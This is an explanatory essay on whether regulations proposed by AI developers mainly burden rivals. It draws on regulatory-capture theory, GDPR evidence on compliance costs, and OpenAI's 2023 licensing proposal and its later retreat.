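# Whether regulations proposed by AI developers bind the proposer or mainly its rivals

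## The charge against developers who ask for regulation, and how to test it

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to regulate them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a US Senate committee that an agency should license the development of large AI models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help build the next one. Most businesses fight limits on what they do, so these requests have drawn suspicion. Critics say the companies want rules that will hurt their competitors more than themselves.

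The usual name for the accusation is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Whether the accusation holds for a particular rule depends largely on the rule's incidence, the economic term for who ends up bearing a cost. This may not be the party the rule names.

### What the critics allege

The best-known version of this charge comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.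 Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

That post contains three separate claims: the dangers are exaggerated, Anthropic talks about them for commercial gain, and the resulting rules hurt smaller firms. Only the last is about who bears the burden of the rules, and it can be true while the other two are false. A developer may sincerely fear its own product and still back a rule that ruins its rivals, or may cynically back a rule that changes nothing.

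Sacks has since put the charge in several ways, which do not all describe the same thing. In August 2026 he complained that a regulatory agency, a "DMV for AI" (after the US state offices that license drivers), would make developers queue for approval of their models. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, the underlying theory is that only Anthropic could easily comply. In September, after Amodei and Altman had called for slower development, Sacks told them to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In December he objected to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that makers of small custom models cannot.

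Cartels and fixed costs benefit large labs through different mechanisms. In a cartel, the labs gain because they all stop competing at once, whether or not startups are affected. Fixed costs help them because startups cannot pay. The December objection applies to only part of the plan it criticized. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, but a compulsory wait delays the developers that have a new frontier model to deploy.

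Others share Sacks's suspicion. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, a free-market economics site, attacked Altman's 2023 proposal, arguing that the capital needed to train a large model already makes entry difficult and that also requiring a licence would make it nearly impossible. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller complains that Amodei is building a "protective moat" around a firm that was itself small not long ago. Noah, writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. An academic version of the charge, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is that technology companies shape the statutes they call for until these "convert public fears into private moats". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and head, conceded the premise in 2018 when he said of social media that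 a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules and that a smaller one might struggle (quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, 2026).

Timothy Carney's Washington Examiner column *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026) argues that AI follows an old pattern. His later piece, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), argues that "capture" is the wrong word because firms capture something that began outside their control, whereas big business created these rules and already has "custody" of them. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how this could happen without any plot. The public is anxious, and lawmakers who want rules but lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate. If Carney is right, watching how an agency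 behaves once a law is in force will come too late, because the advantage would already be written into the law's thresholds, exemptions and definitions.

In a post that Kahn describes, Amodei answered that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. Anyone can check that claim against the text of a bill, which makes it more useful than most of what the two sides say about each other.

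### The economics behind the charge

The theory goes back to "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler treated regulation as a product that an industry obtains from government and that can keep out would-be competitors, whereas the common assumption had been that governments regulate to correct market failures. As a rule, Stigler wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The phrase "regulatory capture" was applied to the theory later and appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In air travel, for example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly the main routes between American cities, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, as The Alpena News' *Against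 AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes.

Economists have not fully accepted Stigler's rule. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, lists five weaknesses, the first being that Stigler overclaims. Another ProMarket article (2021) argues that too many industries oppose new regulation for the theory to explain where regulation comes from, and that the theory is more useful for explaining what happens once regulation exists. Some AI companies also oppose new rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "capture" to companies that resist regulation by arguing that it stifles innovation, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks means by the word.

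*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a narrower mechanism, in which a firm gains by making its competitors' operations more expensive, even at some cost to itself. For example, a town might have one large automated bakery and several small ones where people shape the loaves by hand. The large bakery backs a higher minimum wage for bakers, which raises its own cost by 2 cents a loaf and the small bakeries' by 20. The small bakeries bake less and charge more, and the price of bread in the town rises by 10 cents. The large bakery now makes 8 cents more on each loaf it sells, although it obeys the same law as everyone else. It can gain this way without driving anyone out of business, as long as the market price rises by more than its own cost. A developer therefore can't answer its critics just by saying "the rule applies to us too."

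In a 1983 essay on "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same regulation. Some American towns close their liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the law because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for the day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, while the bootleggers profit and say little. In AI the same people can play both roles, since executives who warn of catastrophe also own shares in companies that a rule might protect. But the bootleggers' profit doesn't settle whether Sunday closing is a good law, because the Baptists may still be right about drink.

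Rules with real benefits can still favour established firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, where proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive and large companies manage it far more easily than small innovators. Rules can favour established firms without anyone behaving badly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, grants that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

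### Whom a law names, and who pays

A law specifies which firms must file a report, pay a fee or stop work, but those firms can pass some of the cost on to others. When a city taxes landlords, tenants usually bear some of the tax through higher rent. Similarly, a developer that has to pay for safety testing can charge more to the startups that build products on its model, so a rule that applies only to a very large developer can also raise costs for firms it doesn't cover.

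Developers have reason to lobby over which firms a law covers. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to place duties on "downstream" providers, the firms that build on a general-purpose model, rather than on the model's maker. A law that covers every developer equally can also cost one of them almost nothing if that developer already does what the law requires.

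### The rules and the rivals

Many proposals apply only to models or developers above a certain size. A compute threshold covers a model if its training used more than a set number of FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion word-pieces comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^25 but below one of 10^26. A revenue threshold is based on the developer's annual sales and covers different firms. A well-funded startup may spend heavily on training before it has sold anything, while a large software company may train only small models. Laws use these thresholds, alone or together, to define a "frontier developer", a company that trains models at or near the highest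 current capability.

The obligations vary as much as the targets. Some rules require only that a developer publish its safety framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Others require pre-release testing for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Licensing, or approval regulation, forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and a testing rule becomes licensing once a bad result can block release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval regulation, cites several analyses predicting that such regulation will concentrate development in large organizations.

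Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and modify them, so the developer cannot take the model back or watch how people use it. A duty to monitor users may therefore be impossible for an open-weight developer to meet, while it may be only a modest expense for a company that runs its model on its own servers.

"Rivals", then, covers at least four groups: other leading labs, startups, open-weight developers and Chinese firms. The groups overlap, since some Chinese firms publish open weights, and the same rule can help one group and hurt another. Part of Sacks's August complaint was that approval queues would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. If so, a rule that sheltered Anthropic from American startups would also expose it to Chinese competitors, and a company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to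 seek such a rule.

### Five questions for any proposed rule

1. Does the rule cover the proposer? The answer lies in the thresholds and exemptions, and sometimes in the dates, since a rule for future models may spare those already on sale.

2. Must the proposer do anything it does not already do? The right comparison is with what the company would have done without the law. If it already publishes a safety framework, a duty to publish one adds little beyond making it harder to stop. The new work falls on laggards, developers whose safety practices fall short of what the rule would require.

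3. How heavy is the cost relative to revenue, for the proposer and for each kind of rival? Kahn cites a report that put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026. A compliance bill of $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, would be about 0.015% of that, and half the income of a startup with sales of $20 million. An exemption for the startup would bring its direct cost to zero, which is why this question needs the text of the rule as well as the arithmetic.

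4. Does the rule change entry, prices or the leader's lead? A cheap rule can still matter a great deal here. A waiting period involves little paperwork, but it may let followers catch up, or it may hold them in place behind the leader, depending on whom it stops and when. A rule that binds its proposer hard can protect it in this way.

5. Does the burden follow the risk? A hygiene rule costs a dirty kitchen more than a clean one, and nobody takes that as a sign that the clean restaurant has captured the inspectors. If a rule falls mainly on rivals whose models are more dangerous or less well guarded, it is doing its job, whatever its proposer gains.

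The question about risk is the hardest of the five because it can't be settled by adding up costs. Sacks says that Amodei's plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models in particular, because people can download some of them and customize them until few guardrails remain. How dangerous these models are determines whether the cost to their makers is a flaw in the rule or its purpose.

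## What uniform rules cost small and large firms: Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, covers large and small firms alike, from Google to a student with one free app, and economists have studied its effects closely. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It applies to any firm that processes the personal data of EU residents, wherever the firm is based. Firms must limit the data they process and let people see, correct and erase the data held about them. Websites and apps generally need a user's consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

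### What happened after May 2018

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. These vendors handle visitors' data, so under the GDPR each one became a legal risk to the site. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. Between May and December 2018, they opened each homepage up to 14 times through a connection that appeared to be in France, and logged the outside companies the page contacted. One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%.

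Websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market of ten equal firms scores 1,000 (ten times 10²) and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17% for web vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. With Google and Facebook excluded, the index fell 6%.

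France's data regulator later fined Google €100 million and then €150 million, and Facebook €60 million, over their use of cookies, the small files that identify a browser. So the GDPR bound both companies, though for a while it also increased their market share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because these had better products or seemed legally safer. If so, the advantage came from websites' caution, and small vendors would have lost business even if they could easily afford to comply.

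It is less clear how much this mattered, because Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices or revenue, and a larger share of a shrinking market need not mean more business. By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6% more concentrated. Websites may have concluded that they had been too careful, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The study also lacks a control group, because the law changed how sites outside Europe behaved. Vendor use had already been growing by about 6% a year, so part of the rebound may be ordinary growth. The sudden jump in May 2018 is hard to attribute to anything other than the GDPR, but the evidence for a lasting shift is weak outside advertising.

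The reported effects on mobile apps are larger and more disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had few users and together held about 3% of the market. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that nobody launched, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as new apps overall. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed.

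In a University of Oxford (2022) response, Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns disputed the law's role in the disappearance of apps. They pointed out that Google carried out its first big purge of outdated apps in 2018. The number of apps on Google's store fell by 116,654 in a single day in late March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect.

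Janßen and colleagues could not find a region unaffected by the GDPR. About 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. They concluded that the law had worldwide effects, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern. The apps that disappeared had received fewer updates than the rest, which is equally consistent with developers avoiding compliance costs and with Google purging outdated apps. The evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps is stronger, because that number also halved on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply.

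Research on startup funding has a better comparison group. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the change in venture deals in the EU with the change in the United States over the same period, which cancels out anything that affected both places equally. After the law took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the US. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, so an American boom is unlikely to explain the gap. First funding rounds fell by 18%. The fall was larger for young companies, at 30% for ventures up to three years old, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal version.

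Some of this decline probably came from uncertainty rather than the cost of compliance. Investors from outside the EU cut their deals by 22%, while investors from the startup's own country cut theirs by 12%. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors had better information about how regulators would enforce the law. A later paper by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors in the EU relied more on European lead investors after 2018. These studies compare European startups with startups elsewhere. They are good evidence that young firms lost funding, but they do not measure whether Europe's large firms gained from it.

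### Fixed costs, exemptions and the firm in the middle

Suppose a compliance programme costs every developer the same $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for firms whose revenue is below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
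| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm pays a share of its revenue 200 times as large as the share the largest firm pays. Like the large bakery, the largest firm could profit from the rule if its sales held steady and market prices rose by more than 0.1%. An exemption makes that less likely, because small competitors that avoid the cost have no reason to raise their prices.

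The exemption also moves the heaviest burden to the firms just above the threshold. If a developer with revenue of $499 million keeps 20 cents of profit from each additional dollar of sales, growing by $1 million would earn it another $200,000 but leave it owing $10 million. Its revenue would have to reach about $550 million before the extra profit covered the bill, and until then it would be better off staying below the threshold. This matters most to a company that is growing slowly. A startup that doubles its revenue every year would pass from $499 million to $550 million in under two months, so it would be unlikely to plan its business around the threshold.

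California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, imposes additional duties on a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. Anthropic's 2026 proposals also exempt smaller firms. Lawmakers can instead reduce duties gradually according to a firm's size. Under the EU's AI Act, assessment fees for small and medium-sized firms are proportional to their size, and these firms can use simpler documentation forms, according to the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

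Evidence from across the American economy suggests that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on complying with regulation. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated this share by combining descriptions of nearly 20,000 work tasks with a survey of what about 1.2 million workplaces spent on each occupation from 2002 to 2014. The average was 1.34% on their narrowest definition of compliance and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax compliance. The share peaked at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

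If the largest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 1.18% and the smallest about 0.8%. On this measure, the smallest firms have a lighter burden than the largest, contrary to Zuckerberg's remark that following more rules is easier for a larger company. Trebbi and colleagues give two reasons for this pattern. Many rules exempt small firms, so the cost rises as a firm grows and loses its exemptions. Beyond about 500 employees, a firm can give the work to specialists and spread their salaries over a larger business. They found no evidence that laxer enforcement against small firms explains the difference.

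The measure leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them. That cost is probably the biggest deterrent to newcomers, and a survey of workplaces misses firms that never opened. The lighter load on existing small firms is therefore weak evidence that regulation leaves entry easy. For AI, the finding suggests that a size exemption can protect startups and still leave a leader's closest challengers worse off than the leader. In the table, a challenger with $1 billion in revenue pays a share of its revenue ten times as large as the leader's.

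### What AI rules cost, according to whom

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model, or at most $1.34 million for a model that costs $100 million to develop. The estimate covers models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP and assumes the strictest version of the rules then under discussion, the European Parliament's. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published the analysis during the final negotiations over the Act and used it to argue for tougher binding requirements. It therefore had a reason to find low costs, though it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

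The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, has published a much less reassuring estimate for California. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimated that AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems, could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Rinehart opposed the bill and obtained the estimate by asking four large language models, which is weaker evidence than data from firms that have had to comply with a similar law. Rinehart also argues that the bill's definitions were so broad that they would cover almost any computational process a business uses.

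California's government estimated the cost of another set of rules, which require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. It expected these assessments to cost between $89 million and $354 million in total in the first year, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* The range is wide because officials were unsure how many businesses would have to do the assessments. They assumed a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, so a firm that used only lawyers, at about $101 an hour, would pay nearly twice as much. They expected the cost in later years to be 15% to 30% of the first year's. A government that wants to adopt a rule has some reason to keep such estimates low.

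These figures conflict less than they appear to, because The Future Society divided the cost by the investment in a large model, while Rinehart gave a sum for an individual business. Even $6 million over ten years, or $600,000 a year, would be 0.006% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, but 30% for a business with $2 million. Neither California estimate concerns SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the two states' laws on frontier developers, so it would be a mistake to treat either as the cost of those laws.

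### How far the comparison with AI goes

The GDPR affected markets that were very cheap to enter. Google charged app developers a one-time registration fee of $25, according to the University of Oxford response, and before the law about 200,000 new apps appeared on its store every quarter. For many of those developers, a few hours with a lawyer would have cost more than everything else they had spent. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires so much capital that few firms can try. If compliance adds 1.34% to a $100 million investment, a company that can raise the $100 million can almost certainly raise the additional $1.34 million.

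This weakens the argument that compliance costs will keep newcomers out of frontier AI, but it does not answer Crombie and Nicastro's objection to licensing. The Future Society's estimate covers duties that a developer can meet by spending money, but an agency can delay or refuse a licence, so a company may spend $100 million on a model and then be unable to sell it.

The GDPR also restricted the way many firms made money. In the survey by Janßen and colleagues, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue under the new law. By contrast, a duty to test a model or publish a safety framework does not affect the developer's income unless it delays a release or keeps a product off the market. Frontier AI rules also usually exempt small firms, whereas the GDPR applied to nearly everyone who handled personal data.

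Startups that build products on someone else's model are much more like the app developers. They need little capital, there are many of them, and nobody knows which will succeed. A rule that applies to them directly, or that leads the large developers to pass duties on to them by contract, could reduce entry in the way Janßen and colleagues describe.

AI customers could also favor large vendors, as the websites did, even under a rule that exempts small developers. Suppose the government tests only the largest developers' models. A hospital choosing between two models may pick the one that has passed, because the exempt developer has no result to show. The small developer would then lose a customer, even though the exemption saved it the cost of compliance. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting exempt developers take the same test voluntarily at a price they can afford.

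## OpenAI's 2023 proposal to license powerful models

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. People usually remember the testimony as a request for a licensing agency. Altman set out the proposal first in a written statement, then in spoken answers, and finally in written answers in June, and the three versions differ on who would have borne the burden.

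### What Altman and Microsoft asked for

Altman's (2023) prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers of the most powerful models would test them before release, with outside help, and publish the results. The recommendation did not quantify the threshold, exempt small firms, or call for a new US agency.

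The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, contains the full questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three specific reforms, Altman named such an agency first. The others were independent audits and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

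Altman narrowed the proposal in other answers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the law should cover, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest but that a capability threshold would be more accurate, and gave as examples the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would follow a different framework. They would still have to "comply with things", Altman told Senator Peter Welch, but the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

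In follow-up written answers on June 22, Altman (2023, *Questions for the Record*) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. He said two questions were still open: how to define these models, and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily.

On May 25, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call in a paper called *Governing AI* and added much more detail. It proposed a new regulator and licences for both training and deploying "highly capable" models. Licensees might have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and let outside experts test the model. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and later replacing it with one based on capabilities, but it did not give a number either.

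Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centres that run these models. This rule would have bound the company directly, because it owns such data centres. Microsoft could also have gained if smaller cloud companies failed to qualify, because AI developers would have had fewer places to rent computers. Microsoft said developers would have several licensed vendors to choose from and could build their own facilities if they met the standards. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body.

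### A licence can keep a firm out

Altman's written phrase, "licensing or registration", covers two very different rules. A developer that only has to register, or to publish its test results, can release its model once it has filed the documents, and officials who think the model is dangerous have to take action against it. Under licensing, the developer needs approval first, so officials can stop a release by not deciding.

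This makes a licence much riskier for a new firm than a disclosure duty. Suppose an agency refuses one application in ten after the developer has spent $100 million on training. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, far more than The Future Society's highest estimate of compliance costs, and its investors may demand more than that for taking the risk. A refusal before training costs less but still keeps the firm out of the market. A company with other models on sale can survive a refusal that would bankrupt a startup with only one.

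Economists know this problem from occupational licensing. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that medical licensing let doctors keep their incomes high by limiting the number of new doctors. The people who understand a trade well enough to judge applicants usually work in it, and they earn more when fewer applicants succeed. Something similar could have happened in AI. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the new rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. Microsoft promised to help governments define the threshold and the requirements for a licence.

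There are still good reasons to require licences. In his June answers, Altman pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where mistakes can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, publishing the test results after its release would be little use.

### Who would have needed one

Under the proposal, OpenAI would have needed a licence for its next major model, and so would any challenger that reached the threshold. Because the threshold had no number, nobody could say how many companies the rule would cover, or whether a well-funded startup would be among them.

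OpenAI already did much of what a licence would have required. It had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, with help from outside experts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether the model could carry out certain tasks on its own. A duty to test would therefore have required little new work from OpenAI and mainly affected developers that tested less. Fixed pass marks set by an agency would have been a bigger change, because OpenAI could no longer have decided for itself which results were good enough for release. Kennedy asked in writing which tests a model had to pass before OpenAI released it. Altman replied that the company was constantly refining its process, and that it sometimes set numerical targets and sometimes relied on broader judgment.

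The treatment of models already on sale could have mattered more than any of this. New occupational licensing laws often exempt existing practitioners from the new standard, which economists call grandfathering. Altman's focus on future generations of models would have had a similar effect for GPT-4, but whether that protected OpenAI would have depended on which models Congress chose to cover.

Suppose the law had required a licence for every model released after January 1, 2024 that used at least as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence, while a startup with an equally capable model would have had to apply for one. If the review took six months and the startup was spending $10 million a month, the startup would have spent $60 million during the review, before its first sale.

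If the law had applied only to models more capable than GPT-4, the startup could have matched GPT-4 without a licence, and OpenAI would probably have been among the first companies to need one. For a time, the rule would have held back the leader and helped its followers. Altman's wording fits this second version better, because it concerned models more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". It did not specify who would decide that a model had been shown to be safe, and the most detailed evidence about GPT-4 came from OpenAI's own tests.

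The second version would also have matched the risk more closely. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, as Microsoft acknowledged, since developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. But a capability threshold needs reliable tests, which barely existed in 2023. Altman also conceded to Welch that a smaller model can still cause great harm, so any exemption for small developers would have left some of the risk uncovered.

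### The critics, and Altman's reply

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made the standard objection in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* that companies such as OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down emerging competitors that lacked the money and lawyers to comply. Riedl also warned against assuming that only AI companies know enough to write and enforce the rules, because they could then choose what they are held accountable for. In Econlib, Crombie and Nicastro argued that staying ahead through innovation is expensive, and that OpenAI could protect its profits more cheaply by having the government reduce the number of firms that enter the market.

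Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, was also suspicious of licensing, according to The Verge. But in remarks on the institute's site, she said that Altman's suggestions did not go far enough and should include limits on biometric data and on the use of AI in policing. She found it ironic that people who warned of harm were rapidly releasing the technology for commercial use. On this view, the proposal helped OpenAI by leaving things out, since a licence for future models would not have applied to ChatGPT.

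Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train frontier models because of the resources required, so there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", GeekWire reported. He said that any rules Congress passed should preserve the energy of the startups building their own models. This is a good reply to the claim that licensing would crush small firms, provided that Congress set the threshold high enough. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the next company trying to reach the frontier, which would need the agency's approval as well as the money. Altman also told Booker that having few companies at the leading edge has dangers but also benefits, because there are fewer to watch, and an agency that agreed would have had little reason to welcome another applicant.

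At the hearing, IBM and Hawley suggested alternatives that would have placed the burden elsewhere. IBM, whose privacy chief Christina Montgomery also testified, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, which would have put more of the duties on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue.

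Lawsuits would have reached products already on sale, including ChatGPT. Altman's written answers on liability were more guarded than those on licensing. He wrote that AI services, the companies building on them and users should share responsibility. He said overly strict liability could lead developers to restrict what their products do, but he also warned against rules that were too lax.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

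The European Union was already writing a law that might cover the models OpenAI was selling. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of the company's contacts with EU officials. The most important is a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent in September 2022, eight months before Altman's testimony. In it, the company argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

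The argument aligned OpenAI with Google and Microsoft, which wanted the Act's strictest duties to fall on firms that applied a model to a high-risk use. Those firms were often smaller than the model's maker. Altman later said in Washington that the pressure should be on the leading companies.

OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have treated generative AI as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. The European Parliament's text of June 14, 2023 omitted the amendment and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. Perrigo's documents cannot show how much OpenAI influenced the text, since larger companies were lobbying for similar changes. OpenAI said that it had written the paper at policymakers'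 request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He then said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asks for regulation and boasts of its safety work, but refuses suggestions to make that work the legal minimum.

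OpenAI's two positions are easier to reconcile than Leufer allows, because it supported strict rules for models that did not yet exist and resisted them for products it was already selling. A company might do this because it believed that current models were fairly safe and later ones might be catastrophic, or because it wanted to look responsible without taking on immediate obligations. But OpenAI did work to reduce its own regulatory burden in the EU, so its general calls for regulation are poor evidence that it would accept a particular rule.

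### The retreat in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Asked how far the United States was ahead of China, he said "not a huge amount of time". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi described Altman's testimony as the last step in a turn towards opposing all meaningful regulation. That description goes further than the remarks Goldman reported, but a licence that an agency can delay or refuse does slow a developer down.

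Self-interest could explain both OpenAI's proposal and its retreat. A licensing rule might have sheltered OpenAI from American startups in 2023, but the competitors that worried senators in 2025 were Chinese. An American licence would have delayed OpenAI without stopping a Chinese company from training its next model. The retreat still counts against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that saw licensing as a valuable barrier should have kept asking for it, especially with competitors close behind.

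Politics could also explain these changes. In 2023 senators from both parties were asking how to restrain AI, and OpenAI risked very little by supporting a licence that had no set threshold and was not part of any bill. By 2025 the Trump administration wanted to build AI faster, and a developer that still asked for licensing would have annoyed the government and had almost no chance of getting it.

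The retreat is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 warnings, if they were sincere. Altman had said that licensing would be needed as models became more powerful, and by 2025 they were considerably more powerful. He may have come to think that falling behind China was the greater danger, which would be an honest reason to change position. OpenAI has since changed position again, with a 2026 blueprint that calls for mandatory testing. None of this changes who the 2023 licence would have burdened, because a challenger waiting for permission would have lost the same six months whether or not Altman was sincere.

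## California's SB 1047 and the large developers that opposed it

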